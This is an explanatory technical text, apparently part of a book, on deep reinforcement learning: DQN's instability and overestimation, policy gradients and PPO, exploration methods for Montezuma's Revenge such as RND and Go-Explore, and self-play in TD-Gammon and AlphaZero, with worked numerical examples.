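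Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) describes the same mechanism in general terms: an off-policy agent may not update the values it bootstraps from often enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points to a small example that Leemon Baird constructed in 1995, in which learning diverges without a deep network, and notes that DQN has all three ingredients. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the problem to the lack of a fixed objective, since each update changes the target of the next one. The basic form of temporal-difference learning has been proven to converge with on-policy data and a linear function in place of the network.

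In practice, deep networks seem to fail less dramatically. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) reports that they tend towards "soft divergence", in which estimates become very inaccurate but don't grow without limit. For example, with rewards clipped to at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so a Q-value of 1,000 is impossible. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their seven games in 2013, even without a target network.

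A more common fault in DQN is overestimation. The target uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often the one with the largest positive error. Suppose all actions in a situation are equally good, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. With $m$ actions, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which is 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for eighteen. Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to the estimates for earlier situations.

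*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* compared DQN's predictions with the returns its agents actually collected. The predictions were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores dropped just as the estimates began to rise sharply. The paper's fix, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the best next action and the target network to evaluate it, so when one network overrates an action, the other doesn't necessarily overrate it too. With no other changes, the median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7 percent.

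They concluded that overestimation, not the deadly triad itself, had caused the instability in those two games. This seems right, because Double DQN contains the whole triad and still learned both games much more steadily. But it did worse in some games, such as Centipede, where the score relative to the human tester fell from 63 percent with DQN to 21 percent with Double DQN.

### What keeps the estimates steady

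Replay and target networks reduce these dangers but don't remove them. Replay makes batches more varied, but the stored steps come from older policies, so the data are further off-policy. In the one-weight example, a target network would hold the target for A at 1.8 between refreshes, so ten updates would take $w$ to 1.52 instead of 2.16. But at the next refresh, the target would jump to about 2.7 and $w$ would keep growing.

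Recent theory is consistent with this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that target networks stabilize learning without changing its final result, though for the related problem of inferring people's rewards from records of their choices. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) distinguishes DQN's periodic copying from soft averaging, in which the target network's weights move gradually towards those of the current network. Both methods work well in experiments, but the usual theory doesn't fully explain why.

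Researchers have since extended and simplified DQN. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six extensions and achieved the best Atari results of its time. SAC and TD3, two popular algorithms from 2018, train two value networks and use the smaller estimate in the target, which counters overestimation. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) still treats this as a standard technique. It also describes work from 2025 that saves memory by having the current and target networks share every layer except the last. Target networks remain in wide use, and *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as the usual way to stabilize the objective.

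In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) introduced PQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neither a target network nor a large replay memory. It relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs inside a layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. This limits the size of the numbers that reach the last layer, whatever data the agent trains on. The researchers proved that with wide enough layers and a mild penalty on large weights, the updates converge even off-policy. In their test on Baird's example, the combination stopped the divergence, mostly because of layer normalisation. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the estimates converge to the correct values.

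PQN replaces the replay memory with many copies of the game running in parallel. The copies are in different situations, so each batch of experience is both varied and recent. Its targets also use more than one step of play. A number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 sets the mix, with 0 giving the one-step target and 1 giving the actual return. With λ at 0.65, a single straight walk down the corridor would give Q-values of 0.171, 0.293 and 0.5, whereas the one-step rule gives 0, 0 and 0.5. Of the λ values tried on a set of ten Atari games, 0.65 was clearly the best.

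PQN needed about an hour of training per game, while Gallici and colleagues put Rainbow's training time at around three days. PQN matched Rainbow's median score but used somewhat more game experience. Adding a replay memory of a million steps left PQN's final performance unchanged and made training take about six times as long. The Atari results come from only three training runs per game.

### Learning the policy directly

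An agent can learn a policy without Q-values. This is difficult because the agent must estimate how the expected return changes with the policy's weights after trying only some of the actions.

Start with a single decision. The policy gives action $a$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, and the action brings return $R(a)$. The expected return and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a), \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

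The sum requires the return of every action, and the agent sees the return of only one. The way round this is to multiply and divide by the probability. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

This is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the agent can act, observe the return and estimate the gradient as $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$. Each estimate is noisy but correct on average.

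An episode with many steps works the same way. Its probability is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. Without discounting, this leaves

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,R_t\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over episodes and $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ on. Rewards from before step $t$ drop out because the action at $t$ couldn't have affected them. The formula requires no knowledge of how the environment works, and the reward can come from any rule at all, even one with sudden jumps.

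This basic method, REINFORCE, is simple enough to demonstrate with a small network. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes how Andrej Karpathy used it to train a network with one hidden layer of 200 units to beat Atari Pong.

Raw returns make the updates noisier than necessary. If every return in a game is positive, each update raises the probability of whatever the agent did, including its mistakes, and good actions gain probability relative to bad ones only because their updates are larger. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, removes much of this noise. The subtraction doesn't bias the gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and the extra terms cancel on average.

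Suppose there are two actions with one adjustable score each, and the policy turns scores into probabilities as $\pi(1) = e^{\theta_1}/(e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2})$. Both scores start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The agent takes the first action and gets a return of 1, with a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1. The gradient of $\log\pi(1)$ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first score and −0.5 for the second. Multiplying by the surplus of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 gives changes of 0.25 and −0.25, and the new probability of the first action is

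$$\frac{e^{0.25}}{e^{0.25}+e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.62$$

If the agent had taken the second action and got 0, the surplus would have been −0.5 and the update would have been the same. Without the baseline, the first outcome would have raised the probability to 0.73 and the second would have changed nothing. The average change in the scores is the same with or without the baseline, but with the baseline each update no longer depends on which action the agent tried.

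### The critic and the advantage

An average return is a crude baseline because some situations are better than others. An agent that reaches a winning position will probably get a high return even if its next move is poor. Actor-critic methods therefore train two things together: a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic. The critic predicts the return from each situation, and the actor learns from the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted.

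The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the situation. The simplest estimate uses one step:

$$\hat{A} = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the critic values the current situation at 0.5. The agent acts, gets no reward and reaches a situation that the critic values at 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated advantage is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the update makes the action more likely without waiting for the end of the episode. The same number is also used to raise the critic's estimate for the first situation, which was evidently too low.

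This brings back bootstrapping and its faults. If the critic is wrong, the advantage is wrong in the same direction every time, whereas actual returns are noisy but correct on average. Most implementations mix several steps of real reward with the critic's estimate, much as PQN does with λ. An error in the critic usually does less harm than an error in DQN's Q-values, because the actor takes only a small step for each batch and no maximum selects the largest overestimate.

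### Proximal policy optimisation

The policy gradient is valid only for the policy that collected the data. After one update the policy is different, so strictly the agent should throw the data away and play again. Large updates are also risky, because a bad one produces a worse policy, which then collects worse data.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, addresses both problems. It makes several passes over each batch and removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected it. For every action in the batch, the software calculates the ratio $\rho$ of the action's new probability to its old one, and training maximises the average of

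$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

The clip function limits the ratio to a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2 ($\epsilon = 0.2$). This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the one used for random actions.

In the two-action example, the first update raised a probability from 0.5 to 0.62, a ratio of 1.24. PPO clips this ratio to 1.2. With an advantage of 0.5, the objective is 0.6 instead of 0.62, and it stays at 0.6 however much further the probability rises. The gradient for this action is therefore zero, so another pass over the batch won't raise its probability again. Without clipping, repeated passes could drive the probability towards 1 because of a single lucky result.

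Taking the minimum matters when an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose the advantage is −0.5 but the ratio has risen to 1.3 because updates for other situations changed the same network weights. The unclipped term is −0.65 and the clipped one is −0.6. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so training can bring the probability back down. Clipping doesn't strictly limit the ratio, because updates meant for other actions can still push it well outside the range.

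Gallici and colleagues describe PPO as the "de facto choice" of practitioners and a strong baseline across common tasks, but note that it has no convergence proof for neural networks and that its success depends on many interacting implementation details. It has become the default because it usually works after tuning and runs well on modern hardware. A graphics processor can simulate thousands of copies of an environment at once, and PPO can discard each batch of data after using it. DQN keeps a store of past experience, which can fill the processor's memory when a game has large observations. In Craftax, a survival game for testing agents, this store would take around 30 gigabytes.

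### Choosing between them

The choice between learning Q-values and learning a policy directly often depends on the possible actions. DQN has one output per action, which works for the 18 actions of an Atari joystick. For a robot arm with seven joints and ten levels of force per joint, it would need ten million outputs. A policy network can instead output an average force and a spread for each joint, which is 14 numbers. It can also learn to act randomly, which some tasks require. In rock-paper-scissors, it can learn to play each option a third of the time, whereas an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value is easy to beat.

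Replay is especially useful when experience is hard to collect, as on a physical robot. SAC and TD3 suit this setting because they train a policy for continuous actions together with value networks that learn from stored experience. Both methods need a pair of value networks because of the risks of off-policy bootstrapping.

When simulation takes little compute and the agent has few actions to choose from, the evidence no longer clearly favours PPO. On the ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO, learned from less experience and finished in 1 hour instead of 2.5. In Craftax, PQN reached 16 percent of the maximum score and PPO reached 15.3 percent. PQN's developers ran these comparisons, and they had more reason to tune PQN than PPO.

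Neither family of methods helps until the first reward arrives. The Q-values in the corridor stay at 0, and a policy gradient is also 0 when it is multiplied by a return of 0. PQN reached human level in 40 of 57 Atari games and fell short mainly in games where random actions rarely lead to a reward.

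## Getting from random actions to a first reward

An agent starts out acting more or less at random because it has no rewards to learn from yet. How long this lasts depends mostly on how many correct choices it must make to reach the first reward.

### How long random action takes

Suppose an agent must make $n$ correct choices in a row between two actions, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Let $E_n$ be the average number of steps this takes at random. The agent first has to make $n-1$ correct choices, which takes $E_{n-1}$ steps on average, and then takes one more step. Half the time that step is right. Otherwise the agent starts again and needs another $E_n$ steps:

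$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2 = 2^{n+1} - 2$$

For 10 choices this is 2,046 steps, a little over two minutes of play at 15 decisions a second. For 20 choices it is 2,097,150 steps, or 39 hours, and for 30 it is four and a half years. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained a standard policy-gradient agent on such a chain and found that its training time also grew exponentially with the chain's length.

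Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game on which DQN scored 0, has become the usual test case. The player explores a temple and earns the first reward by picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. If each of these five parts had a one in ten chance of success, one attempt in 100,000 would reach the key. Salimans and Chen put the actual rate for random play at about one reward in half a million steps.

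DQN made 50 million decisions, so it may well have picked up the key a few times. But it used each stored step in only about eight batches before overwriting it, which is probably too few to learn a long route. A single success is often not enough, so the agent has to find the reward again before the effect of the first one fades.

### Occasional random actions

An agent faces an exploration–exploitation trade-off when it chooses actions. It exploits what it knows by picking the action with the highest estimated reward, and it explores by trying any other action, which may give less. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. An agent that tries each once will most likely get 1 from the first and 0 from the second. If it only exploits from then on, it never finds out that the second is better. Trying the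 second action more often would correct the estimate, but most of those tries would give no reward.

An ε-greedy policy explores by choosing a random action a set share of the time, ε, and otherwise taking the action it ranks highest. This requires almost no computation and works in games like Breakout, where a few lucky moves score a point. It works badly when the reward requires several unusual actions in a row. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the agent takes the lower-ranked action only 5 percent of the time. If a reward requires ten correct actions in a row and the agent's estimates favour the wrong action at five of those steps, it reaches the reward about once in 4 million attempts, compared with once in 1,024 for purely random play.

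Random actions also cause failures after the agent has learned which actions are correct. On a chain of 20 steps, an agent with perfect estimates still fails on 64 percent of its attempts, because its chance of taking the correct action at every step is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. This is one reason to lower ε during training.

### An entropy bonus

A policy network already acts at random to some extent, but training can make it nearly certain of one action before it has properly tried the others. An entropy bonus counteracts this. It adds a multiple $\beta$ of the policy's entropy to the objective:

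$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely actions, 0.33 if one has a probability of 0.9, and 0 if the policy always takes the same action. The bonus reduces the return somewhat for as long as it applies. If two actions return 1 and 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy under the combined objective takes the better action only 88 percent of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy almost always takes the better action, but the bonus does less to keep the agent trying other actions.

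The entropy bonus can't shorten the wait for a first reward in the chain, because the policy with the highest entropy chooses uniformly at random. With 20 choices, that policy takes 2,097,150 steps on average to reach the reward. Entropy measures how varied the actions are, and varied actions can still keep leading to the same few places.

### Counting visits

A count-based bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations it has seldom visited. The agent trains on the environment's reward plus a bonus such as $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to situation $s$. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. In the chain, the agent now gets a bonus for reaching each new point, so it can learn the way there and then needs only one more correct choice to reach the next. Unlike shaping with potentials, the bonus can change which policy is best,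 although this effect fades as the counts rise.

Counting works with a table, but almost every screen of a video game is new in some detail, so nearly all the counts would be 1. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts to deal with this. They trained a model that estimates the probability of a screen and measured how much this probability rises when the model trains on the screen once more. If it is $\rho$ before and $\rho'$ after, the pseudo-count is

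$$\hat{n} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If training a model on a screen once more raises the probability it assigns to that screen from 0.01 to 0.02, this implies about one earlier visit, while a rise from 0.01 to 0.011 implies about ten. A screen that has never appeared can still get a positive count if it resembles screens that have. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that DQN with an exploration bonus based on these counts explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and reached 6,600 points at best. The paper adds that such methods are hard to scale up to many copies of a game running in parallel.

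### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation (RND), replaces the counts with a prediction error. Two networks receive the current screen. The first has random weights that never change, so its output is an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers for each screen. Gradient descent trains the second to reproduce these numbers on the screens the agent encounters. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, which is small for familiar kinds of screen and large for new ones. To check this, the researchers trained the second network on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on that other digit fell as the number of examples rose.

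"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" adds its exploration bonus to PPO, with separate value estimates for the game score and the bonus. The bonus estimate continues past "game over" into the next game, because otherwise the agent would lose all its future bonuses by dying and would avoid risky jumps into unknown rooms. The score estimate stops at "game over" so that an agent can't benefit from collecting an easy early reward, dying on purpose and repeating. Discount factors of 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the bonus gave the best results.

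RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for PPO without the exploration bonus and 4,753 for human players. An agent trained only on the bonus found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. It also earned points, because the keys and doors that lead to new rooms are worth points. The bonus adds little computation, but most runs took nearly 2 billion frames.

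The method was much weaker at planning far ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. The room that completes the level lies behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them and give up the points for opening two easier doors. The novelty bonus rarely made up for those points. In Pitfall!, a jungle game with even rarer rewards, RND scored −3. Burda and colleagues also noticed agents jumping back and forth over the skull after collecting every reward they could reliably get, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in their experience.

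### When the novelty never runs out

Many earlier bonuses rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next screen. An agent trained this way can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

The same problem can occur without a television. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on this older kind of bonus and kept the rest of their method the same. Their version of Montezuma's Revenge sometimes repeated the previous action, as the current Breakout software does, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room the next screen would show. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. RND avoids this problem because its predictor learns a fixed function of the current screen, which involves no randomness. But *Decoupling Exploration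 and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) warns that RND can keep rating random observations as new.

Dharna and colleagues include an account by the developer Whidden of an agent learning to play Pokémon Red. His software stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever a new screen differed enough from all of them. This soon got the agent out of the starting room. But outdoors it stayed in one part of the first town, where the animated water and flowers and the other characters walking about kept producing screens that counted as new. Collecting those rewards was easier than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

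That fix was easy because the cause was visible on the screen. But setting a threshold too high would hide small changes that matter, such as a key disappearing from a room. Another remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors, since practice doesn't make static more predictable. Burda and colleagues considered such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale. An agent using a recent version from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while one using RND needed 50 million.

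### Returning before exploring

Novelty bonuses run out as the agent collects them. Suppose an agent explores part of a left-hand corridor, then switches to one on the right. By the time it finishes there, it has used up the bonuses near the start, so nothing leads it back to the unexplored end of the left corridor. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues call this detachment in *First return, then explore* (2020). They also describe derailment, in which an agent has to repeat a long, exact sequence to get back to a promising place, and the random actions meant for exploring knock it off course on the way. The 64 percent failure rate on the chain of 20 is an example of derailment.

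The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of places it has reached in a game. It picks one, returns to it, takes random actions from there and adds any new places it finds to the archive. It shrinks each screen image until similar screens become identical, then treats those screens as one place, called a cell. The archive stores the best route found so far to each cell. Returning to a cell is easy in a simulator because the software can save the game's state and load it again.

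If the software always resumed from the furthest point reached in the chain, each new point would take two tries on average, so a chain of 20 would take an average of 40 steps instead of 2,097,150. If it resumed from a random point in the archive each time, it would take an average of 420 steps.

This search produces a recorded list of actions, which fails as soon as the game responds differently. A second phase therefore trains a policy, using an algorithm that Salimans and Chen developed for human demonstrations. The agent starts near the end of the recorded run and learns to finish from there, then starts a little earlier each time until it is starting from the beginning. This phase takes so much computation that Ecoffet and colleagues ran it on only 11 of the 55 Atari games they searched.

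The trained policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers defined cells by the player's position, room, level and keys, the average was 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. The definition of a cell therefore matters a great deal. Cells have to group enough frames together to keep the archive manageable while still giving the agent different places to return to.

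A test with a simulated robot arm gives better evidence that returning is what helps. The arm earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus also found none, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as much experience. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves.

A physical robot can't load a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that doesn't need to load saved states, but its agent has to learn a policy for returning to chosen cells.

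### Scores from DQN to 2026

DeepMind's *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) explores using a novelty bonus, without saved states. The bonus combines two measures of novelty. One compares the current screen with others from the same episode and resets when the next one begins. The other, RND, fades over the whole of training and multiplies the first by a factor between 1 and 5. The agent learns 32 policies that give the bonus different weights and use different discount factors. At the start of each episode, a controller picks one, favouring those that have recently brought high game scores. The agent can therefore explore heavily in one game and very little in another.

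Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It trained on 90 billion frames per game, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduced its successor, MEME. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57's tests were mostly deterministic and therefore easier than the usual standard.

The main results on Montezuma's Revenge are as follows. Conditions differ between studies, so small gaps mean little.

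| Method | Average score | Loads saved states to explore |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 0 | No |
| PPO without a bonus (2018) | 2,497 | No |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,700 | No |
| Human players | 4,753 | – |
| Agent57 (2020) | above 4,753 | No |
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | No |
| MEME (2022) | 9,429 | No |
| BYOL-Hindsight, a later surprise bonus (2023) | about 14,500 | No |
| Go-Explore, cells from screens (2020) | 43,791 | Yes |
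| GowU (2026) | 196,312 | Yes |
| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge (2020) | 1,731,645 | Yes |

In Mhammedi and Cohan's method, GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), many copies of the game advance in parallel with mostly random actions. Whenever some copies lose a life, the software replaces them with duplicates of the survivor that has the highest score or, in a tie, the most novel screen according to RND. If all of them die, the software returns them to earlier saved states. The search uses no cells and trains no policy. As with Go-Explore, a second phase learns from the best runs. Exploration failed when the researchers left out the novelty measure. They also had to add a rule against exploiting a bug in Montezuma's Revenge.

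GowU averaged 101,972 points on Pitfall!, where Go-Explore without game knowledge had reached about 6,950. It also solved tasks for a simulated robot hand, such as opening a door and hammering in a nail. The only rewards in these tasks were for completing the task and, during the search, for first touching the right object. Training the final policies took far more experience than the search did.

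So in 2026, software that can load saved states can explore these games well, while agents that have to play from the start each time have improved much more slowly. Mhammedi and Cohan still call efficient autonomous exploration "a major unsolved problem". They suggest that language models would suit their approach, because going back to an earlier state only requires restoring the earlier text. Work on the games also continues. *TopoExplore* (2026) still tests on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! with cells taken from the game's memory, and *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only the first room, where the key and the door are worth 400 points together. (A human demonstration can also spare an agent the search.)

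### Early rewards that mislead

The first rewards an agent finds can also discourage it from exploring. In Pitfall!, the agent has to get past crocodiles to move forward, but an untrained agent that goes near them usually loses. *Go-Explore* explains that DQN would learn from these losses that standing still is best.

In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues built four small games to test this kind of trap. They used A2C, a common actor-critic method, to train five agents on each level for 5 million frames.

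DeceptiCoins has one path with a few coins nearby and another with more coins further away, and the agent can't switch paths once it has entered one. The agents learned the better path on the smallest level but settled for the nearby coins on the largest.

In WaferThinMints, the agent gets 1 point for each of the first nine mints it eats, but the tenth kills it and costs 20 points. A waiter keeps putting down more mints, so the agent should hold off eating until near the end in case it gets trapped and has to eat its way out. Instead, it ate the first mints right away, avoided the rest for a while and then got trapped. Its average score was −6.21, though longer training might have helped.

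In Flower, a seed is worth nothing and a full-grown flower is worth 10, so agents score more by waiting for the flowers to grow. At first, scores rose as the agents learned where the flowers were. Then the agents became so quick at collecting them that the flowers had no time to grow, and scores fell.

In the game Invest, the agent can give points to three bankers, who later pay back more. Untrained agents invested with all three by accident and did fairly well. During training they learned to avoid the immediate loss and stopped investing. Eventually they returned to the Green banker, who turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps. They never returned to the Red banker, who turns 7 into 15 after 60, although he gives twice the profit per time step. After each investment the agents also ran to a far corner and waited. Getting there took about as long as the banker took to repay them, so they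 had apparently learned that reaching the corner brought the money. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed odd rituals when a machine fed them at regular intervals.

A novelty bonus might have sent the agents down the other path in DeceptiCoins. It seems less likely to help in Flower, where the agents had already earned higher scores before further training lowered them. The experiment tested only A2C with default settings, so it provides little evidence about how often newer methods would fail. Bontrager and colleagues also ran six planning programs, which could simulate the results of their actions before choosing. One of these averaged 605 points on Flower, compared with A2C's 229, but only 18 on Invest, where A2C averaged 70.

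## Learning by self-play and search

An agent that loses every game to an expert has nothing to learn from. Self-play replaces the expert with a copy of the agent, which is exactly as weak as the agent itself. Every game that isn't a draw has a winner and a loser, and the agent can learn from both sides. The opponent improves as the agent does, so nobody has to find a series of increasingly strong teachers.

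For this to work from the first game, two players who move at random have to be able to finish one.

### TD-Gammon

Backgammon meets that condition. The players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions around the board, and a checker goes backwards only when the opponent hits it. By late 1991 Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had built a program called TD-Gammon that learned the game by playing itself. Its first games did end, although they lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 to 60 when people play.

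*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small network with one hidden layer. Its inputs were the number of checkers at each place on the board. Its four outputs estimated the chances that White or Black would win, either normally or by a "gammon", which counts double. The program had no separate policy. It tried every legal move for the dice roll, about 20 on average, and played the one leading to the position with the best estimate.

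After each move, training shifted the earlier estimates towards the latest one. At the end of the game, it shifted them towards the actual result. The number λ set how far back each correction reached. If the network gives White a 0.6 chance in the last position and White wins, the error is 0.4. With λ at 0.5, training uses the full 0.4 to correct the last estimate, 0.2 for the one before it and 0.1 for the one before that.

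Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit the opponent's checkers and avoid leaving its own exposed. The best version that received only the raw board as input had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The stronger versions also used Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, which encoded concepts that experts consider important. The program that came close to the best human players therefore learned through self-play how to weigh its concepts, but people had supplied some of them.

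Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, which had trained for longer and also considered the opponent's possible replies, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which can exceed the difference between two moves. But the positions it compared were nearly alike, so its errors on them were similar. If two moves are worth 0.20 and 0.17 points and the network rates them at 0.30 and 0.27, it still picks the better one.

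TD-Gammon also changed how experts open the game. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving a single checker to a valuable point where the opponent could hit it. TD-Gammon instead split the two checkers furthest from home. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both choices with many different dice rolls, and splitting gave better results. That evidence was somewhat circular, since TD-Gammon played both sides of the test, but a few leading players then tried the move and did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

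The dice also helped with training by leading the program into positions it wouldn't have chosen, so it explored without any added randomness. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, an agent could settle into a terrible strategy that succeeds against a copy of itself in the few positions the two ever reach. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

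AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, first learned to imitate human moves from 100,000 games by strong amateurs, as Quanta Magazine (2017) reported, and then improved by playing itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. Plaat recalls that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and that experts had expected a win like this to take at least another decade.

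AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random moves and gave it only the rules. According to Discover Magazine's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and after 36 hours it had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. It then beat that version 100 games to 0. In a longer run of 40 days, it found and then abandoned some of the corner patterns that people play, as David Silver recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues.

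Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), by removing the parts that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned and mirrored each position to get eight training examples from one, which is impossible in chess because pawns move in one direction. It had also predicted only wins and losses, while AlphaZero allowed for draws. AlphaZero always generated its games with its latest weights, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used the best player so far and replaced it only when a new version won 55 percent of the games in a test match.

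AlphaZero still had some built-in knowledge of its games. The developers gave it the complete rules, which it used to work out where any sequence of moves would lead. They also arranged its inputs and outputs to match the grid of the board, and they stopped very long games of chess and shogi and scored them as draws.

### Monte Carlo tree search

All three programs used Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead before moving. AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. The search uses both to decide which lines of play to examine.

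The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Each simulation starts at the root and follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position, and the software adds it to the tree. The software then works back along the path, using the new value to update each move's average. It flips the value's sign at each step, because a good position for one player is bad for the other. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games.

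The most promising move $a$ is the one with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value of the simulations that went through move $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gave the move, and $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. $N$ is the sum of these counts over all moves in the position, and $c$ is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. That term favours moves that have a high probability from the network and that the search has seldom tried, much as a count-based bonus does.

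Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and $c$ is 1. The search has tried A four times with an average value of 0.1. It hasn't tried B, whose average therefore counts as 0. The scores are

$$A:\; 0.1 + 0.8 \times \frac{2}{5} = 0.42 \qquad B:\; 0 + 0.2 \times \frac{2}{1} = 0.40$$

so the search tries A again. If A's average stays at 0.1, its score is now about 0.40 and B's has risen to 0.45, so the next simulation goes to B. Say it returns 0.4. B's score is then 0.64 and A's is 0.43, and B gets the next simulation too. If the two averages stay at 0.1 and 0.4, then after 800 simulations the search will have tried A about 73 times and B about 727 times. The network preferred A by four to one, and the search has reversed that.

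The network's probabilities let the search concentrate on promising moves. If 800 simulations were spread evenly over the 361 possible opening moves in Go, each move would get only about two. But a low probability can also keep the search from trying a good move. If B's probability had been 0.001, its score after 800 simulations would still have been only 0.03, below A's average, and the search would never have tried it. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the probabilities at the root during training. It also picks its training moves at random in proportion to their visits, whereas in matches it plays the most visited move. These two sources of randomness lead it to explore a wider range of positions, as the dice did for TD-Gammon.

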